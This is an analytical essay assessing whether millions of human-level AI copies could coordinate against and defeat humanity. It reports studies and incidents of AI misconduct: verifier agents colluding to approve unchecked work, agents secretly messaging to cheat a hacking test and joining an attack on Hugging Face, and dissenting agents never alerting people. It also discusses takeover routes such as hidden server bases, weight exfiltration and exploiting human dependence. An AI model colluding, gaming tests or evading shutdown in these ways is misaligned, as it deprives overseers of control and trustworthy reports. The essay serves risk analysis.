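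Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in those two areas and may not extend to others. If this pattern continues, by the time an AI's weakest skills are good enough for it to do "roughly any intellectual task" a remote worker can do, its strongest skills will probably be far better than any person's. So there may never be a merely human-level AI, one that is about as good as a person at everything.

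### A long stop or a short one?

AI progress could still stall near the point where AIs can do most human work. The LessWrong post that estimated the first population of human-level AIs calls this an "AI coldsnap". Possible causes include a war over Taiwan, a government pause, companies' promises to stop if their AIs develop dangerous abilities, and a long wait to fund and complete the next training run. Current methods might also produce an AI that is only 90–95% general, and the missing abilities might be the ones AIs need to improve themselves.

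Some of these are most likely to happen when AI is at around human level, because human-level AI would alarm governments and trigger companies' commitments. In 2026, Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, but President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

The opposing view is that AIs would soon improve themselves well past human level. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" that AI would reach extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives somewhat less than even odds that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist that year.

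METR's trend points the same way. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to a working month in about nine months and to a working year in under two years. METR also saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mother Jones, even most people in the AI safety community expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. The slower progress on judgment and everyday work is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on checkable tasks. However, it supports a later start to the human-level stage more than it supports a longer stage.

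If the human-level stage lasts only months, there will probably never be billions of copies at that level. Even if chips doubled and software improved tenfold every year, 100 million copies would take about 18 months to grow to 8 billion. People would instead face a smaller number of much smarter AIs. Karnofsky's conclusion could still be right, but it would depend partly on how much extra intelligence is worth, which is the dispute he wanted to avoid.

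A long stop would make numbers much more important, but it would also give people time to learn the copies' shared weaknesses. If a chip shortage caused the stop, it would also limit the population. But if a government pause banned training better AIs and let companies run as many copies of existing ones as they liked, the population would keep growing while the AIs stayed near human level, much as Karnofsky imagined.

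## Would the copies act as one side?

Comparing the number of AIs with the number of people predicts a winner only if most AIs side together against most people. The natural objection is that they wouldn't, because many companies and governments would run AIs, and each would want its own to obey it. If some copies turned on people, others could track them down, repair the damage and fight back.

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky calls this balance-of-power argument a reasonable objection to many horror stories about AI. But he thinks it fails if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, because the AIs that people rely on for protection would side with the other AIs. In that case, he says, the relevant comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

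Karnofsky's reply assumes that most AIs would have goals that conflict with human goals, and that they would prefer joining each other to staying loyal, competing or making their own deals with people. It also assumes that they could find and trust each other while their owners were watching. He says little about how they would do this, except for a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

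Copies could easily send each other messages, but a copy that gets an email inviting it to join a revolt can't tell whether another AI or a security team wrote it. Critics of the post added that AIs, like people, would struggle to trust other AIs because nobody can easily check what an AI wants. Tools that let AIs check each other's intentions would probably help owners check their AIs too. But a copy, unlike its owner, can guess what another copy will do by working out what it would do itself.

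### If a tenth of the copies were hostile

Suppose there are 100 million copies, all equally skilled and equally well supplied with computers, and 10 million of them are hostile. The outcome depends mostly on the other 90 million:

| What the other 90 million do | Copies against people | Copies defending people |
|---|---|---|
| All defend | 10 million | 90 million |
| Half defend, half stay neutral | 10 million | 45 million |
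| All stay neutral | 10 million | 0 |
| Half defend, half join the attack | 55 million | 45 million |
| All join the attack | 100 million | 0 |

If 10 million of 100 million copies are hostile and the rest defend humanity, the hostile copies face 90 million other copies as well as people. If the rest stay neutral, people face the 10 million hostile copies without any AI help. Working around the clock at human speed, those 10 million copies do as much work as about 42 million full-time workers, which is less than 1% of the world's working-age population but about four times the number of human researchers. If the rest join the hostile copies, together they do as much work as about 420 million full-time workers.

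Ten million defenders, a ninth of the other 90 million copies, would be enough to match the hostile copies in number. If all 90 million start out as defenders, 40 million of them would have to change sides before the numbers were even. These ratios assume that attack and defence are equally hard, but an attacker can pick one target while defenders have to guard many.

The example also assumes that copies choose sides independently. If each copy had its own 10% chance of being hostile, there would almost always be close to 10 million hostile copies. But if all the copies ran on the same weights, and those weights determined whether they were hostile, there would be a 90% chance that none were hostile and a 10% chance that all 100 million were. The expected number of hostile copies is 10 million in both cases, but only the second case is dangerous in the way Karnofsky describes.

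### Why copies might side with each other

Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they share any goals that training gave the model. Shulman's account of superorganisms relied on this. If the goals are about the state of the world, the copies want the same thing. For example, an AI that wanted people to adopt a particular law would be just as satisfied if another copy brought it about, and might accept deletion to help.

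Copies might also cooperate without communicating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players will probably get 1 point each.

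Suppose a player expects the other to make the same choice with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 3*p* points on average, and defecting earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. For two copies with identical instructions, *p* might be well above that.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because a player's decision to cooperate is evidence that its copy will too, but not under causal decision theory, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

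Many language models seem to accept that being similar to an opponent is a reason to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, making the full switch somewhere between 60% and 80%.

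The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher levels.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the welfare of both players. They seem to have cooperated more from self-interest than from loyalty to other AIs, so they could stop if the payoffs changed. Their cooperation may also be easy to exploit, since some models cooperated in response to similarity scores that were random noise.

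Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, which is a problem for a population of millions. A theorem in the same paper suggests why. Suppose each of *n* players believes that any other player will copy its change of strategy with probability *b*. The gap between a stable outcome and the best outcome they could reach by all acting alike can then be as large as 1 − *b*^(*n*−1) of the range of possible payoffs. If *b* is 99%, the gap is at most 1% for two players but can be as much as 63% for 101 players. These are worst cases, but they mean that near-perfect similarity guarantees much less for a large group than for two players.

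### Why a common origin may not be enough

Copies with the same weights can work for rival users. A seller can tell one copy to get the highest price for a shipment while the buyer tells another to get the lowest. As Kundu and colleagues point out, two AIs are exact copies only if they also have the same instructions and surrounding software. Most of the 100 million copies in the example would do different jobs for different owners, so they wouldn't be exact copies.

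Copies can also have identical goals and still be rivals. If an AI wants to keep itself running, each copy wants the computers for itself. If it wants money in its own account, each copy wants it in a different account. The copies might still form an alliance when it benefits them, as selfish people do, but they would have the same reasons to cheat. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger for AIs that care about the state of the world than for AIs that care about themselves.

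Experiments have found that telling a model it is playing against itself can make it less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which was increased by 60% and split equally. A player got back only 0.8 points for each point it put in, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, even though the pair's combined score was highest when both contributed everything.

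In half of the games, the researchers falsely told each model that its opponent was the same model. Compared with playing an unnamed AI, GPT-4o then contributed about 2.3 points a round less when both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, and about 3 points more when both were told to maximise their own payoffs. Most such differences shrank to less than a point when the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round and no longer asked for reasons. An effect that depends so heavily on wording is a weak basis for solidarity among AIs.

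AIs from different developers have even less in common, because they have different weights and may have different goals. Their owners also have good reasons to keep them loyal, and could use other AIs to watch them. All of this makes a general uprising of AIs against their owners less likely, though loyal AIs could still serve owners who do terrible things.

### What groups of agents have done

Experiments on collusion suggest that shared weights matter less than shared experience and rewards. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that checked each other's work on code. An agent was supposed to approve its partner's work only after seeing a complete log of it, but the logs were too long to send. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, so they could usually gain points by approving the work anyway. An earlier study with the same set-up found this kind of collusion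 in 94% of runs across ten models.

Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs that had started to collude, 15 for each of three models, and then changed one condition at a time:

- **Ending the reward.** Even after a notice that the rewards had stopped, both agents still approved each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model.
- **Replacing one agent, with no reward.** A fresh copy of the same model never joined in. Its partner kept approving unverified work in 56% to 99% of its own verdicts.
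- **Replacing one agent, with the reward still in place.** Collusion returned within five rounds in 43 of 60 runs when the newcomer was the same model, and in 69 of 90 runs when it was a different one.
- **Erasing both agents' memories.** Collusion ended in every case.

A fresh copy with identical weights sided with the original only once it had a reason to, and a different model with the same reason usually did too. This suggests that using several developers' models may not prevent collusion, but controlling the agents' rewards and memories could help. However, the agents were only bending a rule they couldn't satisfy, which is much less serious than plotting against people.

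In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test and meant them to work independently, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and helped each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Greenblatt (2026) reported after METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident.

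*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compared the agents' behaviour with that of people in disasters. One agent came to direct hundreds of others, although nobody had given it that role. Some agents ran experiments likely to end their own runs so that others could learn from the results. But the hierarchy was fragile, and in places the agents clashed or overwrote each other's work. Some refused to take part or challenged what others were doing.

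This is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anyone asking them to, but weaker evidence that AIs in general would take the same side. The agents were all working on the same kind of test, so a trick that helped one could help the others, which wouldn't be true of agents working for rival companies. They were trying to pass the test, not to gain power over people. The 1,200 were only about 1% to 6% of the agents that OpenAI ran, though many of the others may never have seen the messages. The investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate how well the agents coordinated.

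The agents that had doubts are more worrying for anyone who relies on a balance of power, because Simon reports that their doubts very rarely changed what they did. At least once, an agent vetoed another's plan, but only a handful considered alerting a person, and none of them did. In the table's terms, the agents that didn't join in were mostly neutral. Nobody had asked them to guard anything, and agents with that job might behave differently, but owners can't assume that every AI that stays out of a revolt will help stop it.

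### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents there soon appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but in *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding only 17,000 human owners in its database, or about 88 agents per person. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents, and people could post while pretending to be agents.

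In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software that most agents used activated them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was intervening. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li traced six of the site's viral phenomena, including the religion and the manifestos, and found none that clearly began with an autonomous agent.

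Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, and it didn't correlate with the posts' content or the characteristics of the owners' accounts. But it's hard to dispute that outsiders can't tell whether a given agent acts on its own. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents over 61 days, also reaches this conclusion.

Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examines nearly 39,000 active accounts. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, it found that agents' posts didn't become more like the posts they commented on, and that upvotes had no detectable effect on what they wrote next. *MoltNet* (2026), based on 148,000 agents, instead reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of their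 communities and enforced them.

The two studies measured different things, and both probably captured a good deal of human behaviour. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that the activity of about 185,000 agents resembled activity on human forums, but even that resemblance could partly reflect the people behind the agents.

Owners also shaped each agent with a file describing its personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour depended mostly on this file and much less on feedback from other agents. This supports the view that copies follow their own instructions more than a crowd. But agents on Moltbook had no common task and little to gain from working together, so their behaviour can't show how AIs would act if they shared a task and had more to gain from cooperating.

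### If the defenders have strong AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, sets out the balance-of-power argument in detail in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the pessimistic ending of AI 2027, the leading AI gains enormous power and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology while leaving everyone else's defences roughly as they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

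He estimates that cleaner air, rapid detection of infections and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold. Defenders might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose just by making an attack likely to fail in part.

Buterin says this depends on three conditions:

1. The leading AI doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for physical security.
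2. It can't hack and disable everyone's defences at once.
3. It doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he considers a single dominant AI dangerous even if its makers mean well. He calls his arguments speculative. They should be more convincing for human-level AIs than for the superintelligence in AI 2027, because a human-level attacker would be less able to outwit defenders of similar ability.

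Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that relying on one dominant AI is dangerous, but doubted that any trustworthy AI would be available for defense. In his scenario, nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal. He also thought that defenders six months behind the leading AI would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

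Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, replied that a six-month delay seemed acceptable if building the infrastructure for a takeover took years. His point is stronger if AI stays near human level, because a six-month lead would then give the leader a smaller advantage in ability.

In the same discussion, AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised what may be the most serious problem for Buterin's argument. Even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies, they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the defenders' AIs could have the same flaw as the attackers'. Kundu and colleagues cite some evidence of this similarity from studies in which different companies' models made similar errors and were vulnerable to the same attacks.

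A flaw shared across developers would make it much more likely that most copies are hostile at once. Suppose ten developers each run 10 million copies, and each developer has a 10% chance of producing hostile AI. If those chances are independent, the probability that more than half of the copies are hostile is about 1 in 7,000. If one flaw in their common training methods accounts for the whole risk, the probability that all 100 million are hostile is 1 in 10. The true degree of correlation is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but it is unknown.

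But AIs with the same flaw don't necessarily have the same goal. Suppose every developer accidentally trains its AIs to care only about their own scores. None of those AIs would be a reliable defender, and some might build weak defences while appearing to do good work. They would still have no reason to want another company's AI to run the world. To join an attack, they would have to expect a share of the gains and trust the other AIs to hand it over.

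Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought that several hostile superintelligences would probably manage this and divide the spoils, although one of them might prefer a deal with humans. Human-level AIs would find it harder to reach such an agreement among millions of copies. A shared flaw is therefore more likely to leave people without defenders than to unite every AI against them. A government that wanted dependable defenders would need AIs trained substantially differently from the ones it feared. Buying from a second company that used the same methods would help little.

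## Could humans switch the AIs off, and could the AIs do without humans?

Even if every copy took the same side, the AIs would have no bodies, which would limit what they could do to people. They would also run on machines that people own, power and repair. People could cut the power on purpose, and the machines would break down if nobody was left to maintain them.

### Acting without a body

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky replies that AIs could act through human allies and remotely operated equipment. Powerful people work in much the same way; a head of state, for example, acts mostly by talking and signing papers.

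AIs would find human allies most easily while those people didn't know what they were helping with. Most contractors don't investigate a client who pays on time. Recruiting would be harder once AIs had openly attacked people, though human invaders have usually found some collaborators.

According to a paper on robots and advanced AI from RAND, an American research organisation, a software update could one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The paper also says that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. For now, most of the world's robots are fixed to factory floors, so an AI that took them over could stop production but couldn't send them anywhere. Having no body is therefore a handicap for AIs today, but it will shrink as people build more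 robots that can move around.

### Shutting down known data centres

Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers, and the AI population would fall drastically. The AIs in his scenario would therefore need a base where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge AI population, and that governments would hesitate to attack the base once it had enough weapons and human allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

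The electricity such a base would need makes the "huge population" doubtful. On Karnofsky's figures, each copy needs about a tenth of an H100 chip, and a chip in a data centre uses about a kilowatt:

| Copies at the base | H100 chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 100 million | 10 million | 10 gigawatts |

A megawatt is easy to hide in an industrial building. A hundred megawatts would need a large data centre, which could pass as an ordinary business if a human ally owned it. Ten gigawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. These figures assume that the chips run at their full theoretical speed. At a more realistic 5% to 30% of that speed, each base would need 3 to 20 times as many chips and as much power. Better software could reduce these requirements, but with anything like current technology, an AI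 population that rivals humanity would have to run mostly in places that governments can find.

Karnofsky also suggests that AIs might keep using a company's own servers while seeming to do its work, so they wouldn't need a separate base until people noticed. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars and revolutions start fighting quite suddenly when they see a chance to win together.

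Governments might also lose time working out who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind it, because other countries' responses would depend on the answer.

Vox also objects that no single switch would turn off models such as Claude and ChatGPT, because they already run in several data centres at once. This objection is weak while one company controls all the data centres running a model, since it can stop the model in each of them. It becomes serious if the AI has copied its weights to computers that the company doesn't control. Turning off a server stops the copies running on it but doesn't delete weights stored elsewhere, and anyone with those weights and enough chips could start the model again.

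### The cost of switching off

Data centres may be easy to find, but shutting them down could be very disruptive. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue that failures become more dangerous as essential services come to rely on AI, and call for emergency plans. OpenAI already shows some dependence, as researchers there said they would rather lose a large share of their team's staff than the best coding agents.

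If AIs do a tenth of the world's work, switching them all off for a month would directly cost about 0.8% of a year's output. Governments accepted larger losses in 2020, when they closed big parts of their economies to slow a pandemic. If AIs do half the work, the direct cost rises to about 4%, and the indirect harm could be far worse. People might no longer know how to run power grids, hospitals and food distribution without AIs, so a shutdown could kill many people.

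The harm done by a shutdown also depends on how many of the AIs people distrust. If only one developer's AIs turn hostile, its customers can switch to a competitor's, but if governments suspect a flaw in training methods that all developers share, there are no trusted AIs to switch to. A country that shut down its AIs while its rivals kept theirs running would fall behind, which gives each government a reason to wait for the others.

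People could keep the option of a shutdown open by preserving manual controls, training staff to use them and holding drills. These measures cost money in normal times, and competition would push companies to skip them. Karnofsky's argument is strongest here, because the AIs wouldn't need to protect every server if people had become too dependent on the servers to turn them off.

### If an AI has already spread

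Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, considered three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

**Electromagnetic pulses.** Humans could try to disable the AIs by exploding nuclear weapons in space, which produces pulses that can damage electronics and power grids on the ground. One explosion gives a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the public lost electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the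 explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

The United States could try to shut down the internet by disrupting the system that routes traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or disconnecting the main physical junctions. Vermeer thinks the directory might be the easiest target, because 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them are in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The physical network has over 1,000 junctions and 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest junctions and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. A successful shutdown would badly damage the economy and public services. It would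 also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected computer and coordinate that work without the internet.

Humans could use other AI programs against a rogue AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, but they are speculative. Defenders could run them in whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But a search program with enough freedom and capability to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

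Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to give a reliable defence, and thinks that even combining them might not be enough. He concludes that prevention is therefore extremely important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

His pessimism applies to an unusually hard case, in which the AI is already spreading worldwide and can keep functioning without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres, which he says would probably be better when people know where the targets are. The study is good evidence that people might never remove every copy of an escaped AI. It is much weaker evidence about a population of a hundred million copies, most of which would have to run in large, known data centres.

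### What AIs would need to survive alone

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for the point at which AIs could do without people. Self-sufficient AI, as she defines it, is a population of AIs, along with the machines and industry that support it, that could keep multiplying even if every human died. With hardware like today's, the AIs would have to:

- maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations, the electricity grid and the buildings that house their chips
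- mine raw materials, including the very pure quartz that chipmakers need
- turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch chips on them with lithography machines
- build new data centres and power stations
- build and repair the robots that do all this work
- find substitutes when energy or materials run short, and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms

The AIs would stop immediately without electricity, but they could keep using the chips they already had for years. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years, and more efficient software might let the remaining chips run as many copies as before. So the AIs would need to be able to run power stations from the first day, but might have several years to learn to make chips.

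Ability alone wouldn't make AIs self-sufficient. If people still did all the repairs at power stations and then disappeared, AIs that could do the repairs might not have enough robots in the right places. Cotra expects only a short gap between AIs being able to do such work and being self-sufficient. Companies that make chips and AI have strong reasons to automate, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. That seems too short for mines and power stations, where equipment lasts for decades and owners replace it slowly.

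### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will do so within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, they traced much of this gap to a few practical questions.

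#### Hands

Both agree that humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their brains, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make robots useful without any change to their bodies.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up a fragile object requires exactly the right force, and a human hand has many touch sensors to judge it. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned that robots might compensate by combining several simpler sensors. Self-driving cars do this already, adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

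Lee also accepted that robots' clumsy hands might matter less than they seem to. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs, and the robots could still do most tasks. Clumsy hands are therefore a weaker reason for a 50-year forecast than the cost of keeping robots working.

#### Repair

A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is useless to most employers. Lee's example is Starship, whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. When he visited six years earlier, the robots already worked well and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back.

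AIs without humans wouldn't need to make a profit, but they would still need robots that do more work than it takes to keep them running. Suppose each robot fails after seven days of work. If another robot can fix it in one day, repairs take up a seventh of the robots' working time, leaving the rest for other work. If each repair takes seven days, the robots have no time for anything else. They would also have to make the spare parts, which takes more work. So robots mainly need to be able to repair each other quickly, and they could reach that point long before they last as long as people do.

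#### The number of robots

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the necessary abilities to a stock of 100 million or a billion. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of a good enough robot were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think it has started, because today's robots aren't good enough.

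Production of humanoid robots is growing. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The firm had earlier predicted over 50,000 for the whole year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026).

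Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough, but shipments have roughly tripled in a year. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, over 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts China's shipments for all of 2025 at 14,400, about 80% of the world total, which implies around 18,000 worldwide.

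WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a longer forecast from the research firm Smart Analytics Global: about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Starting from 60,000 in 2026, and assuming that no robots wear out, the total number would pass Lee's figures in these years:

| Growth in yearly production | 10 million robots | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
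|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (the forecast to 2030, extended) | 2034 | 2039 | 2043 |
| 2-fold (Cotra's example) | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 3-fold (the past year's rate) | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |

The numbers alone therefore don't rule out Cotra's figure of ten years. But if output doubled every year, factories would make about 61 million robots in 2036, not far below the number of cars and trucks the world now makes in a year. Growth usually slows well before an industry gets that large, though it might not if robots could do much of the work of building the factories.

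It is also unclear whether the current growth will lead to robots that can do the physical work AIs would need. Counterpoint says that most of the recent growth came from robots that serve customers or guide visitors in places such as shops and theme parks, while factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials. It expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. The Chinese company UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its factory model to 5,000 robots, which is some evidence of industrial demand. But greeting visitors is much easier than repairing a power station, so the figures support Cotra's claims about manufacturing robots far more than those about how useful the robots would be.

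Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. That would make people more productive, but AIs would still depend on them. He therefore sees humanoid robots as the best early sign of AI self-sufficiency, and says that rapid growth in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Production in 2026, at least, counted against his forecast.

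#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra gives two reasons why AIs might manage better. Companies could train AIs on this work before any crisis, because automating it would be profitable. Or AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

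Lee and Cotra disagree about how strong the profit motive is. Lee doubts that replacing workers would make an existing chip factory much faster, and he assumes the routine tasks are already automated. Cotra expects the profit to come mainly from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough for AI companies. Collier added that American attempts to build such factories run short of trained people. These points favour Cotra on chips, but chip factories use chemicals, tools and spare parts from thousands of less profitable industries. For those industries, her argument relies on general-purpose robots that can handle unfamiliar work, so her forecast for chips again depends on how good robots become.

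#### The role of superintelligence

Cotra's ten-year forecast also includes a route that doesn't need large numbers of robots. A superintelligence might design microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves from common materials. Lee thinks this could take decades even with a lot of smart AIs. Either way, Karnofsky's argument can't rely on this route, because he assumes AIs no smarter than people. Without it, the chance of self-sufficiency within ten years should be lower than Cotra's estimate.

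### Which kinds of defeat require self-sufficiency?

Karnofsky counts killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone as defeat. AIs could also hold some territory without defeating humanity. These outcomes require very different degrees of independence:

| Outcome | Defeat in Karnofsky's sense? | Must AIs be self-sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | Yes | Yes, if they want to survive |
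| AIs rule people and rely on their labour | Yes, if they enslave or contain everyone | No |
| AIs hold some territory | No | No, if they can trade or have human workers |

Cotra notes that AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society whose members wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He thinks this would be possible at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do, but he doesn't expect people to put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

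People's leverage over the AIs would depend on how many of them the AIs needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AIs running. She can imagine that number falling to thousands as robots take over. Lee can't, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site. Tens of millions of workers could strike or sabotage equipment, so AIs would have to offer them a good life or watch them constantly. Cotra points out that if AIs needed only a few thousand people, they might be able to rely on willing or coerced helpers.

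Holding territory is the least demanding outcome for the AIs, and it is also their base in Karnofsky's scenario. AIs there could buy spare parts and chips from outside, as small countries do, but a blockade would hurt them because they relied on these imports. They would have to deter an attack until they had built their own industry or won control of other people's.

#### RAND's study of extinction

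Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tested whether AI could kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They then looked for ways to prove it wrong in three scenarios:

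- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for it to cause extinction. Even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads exploded, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered diseases.** They couldn't rule out extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. AIs would therefore have to find and kill groups that had isolated themselves.
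- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** They found that extremely potent greenhouse gases could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. But they couldn't say how much AI would contribute to such a plan, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people without being caught, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is a large part of self-sufficiency, though the AI would only have to keep running until extinction was complete. In the disease scenario, they expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that tried this today would probably stop working while many people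 were still alive.

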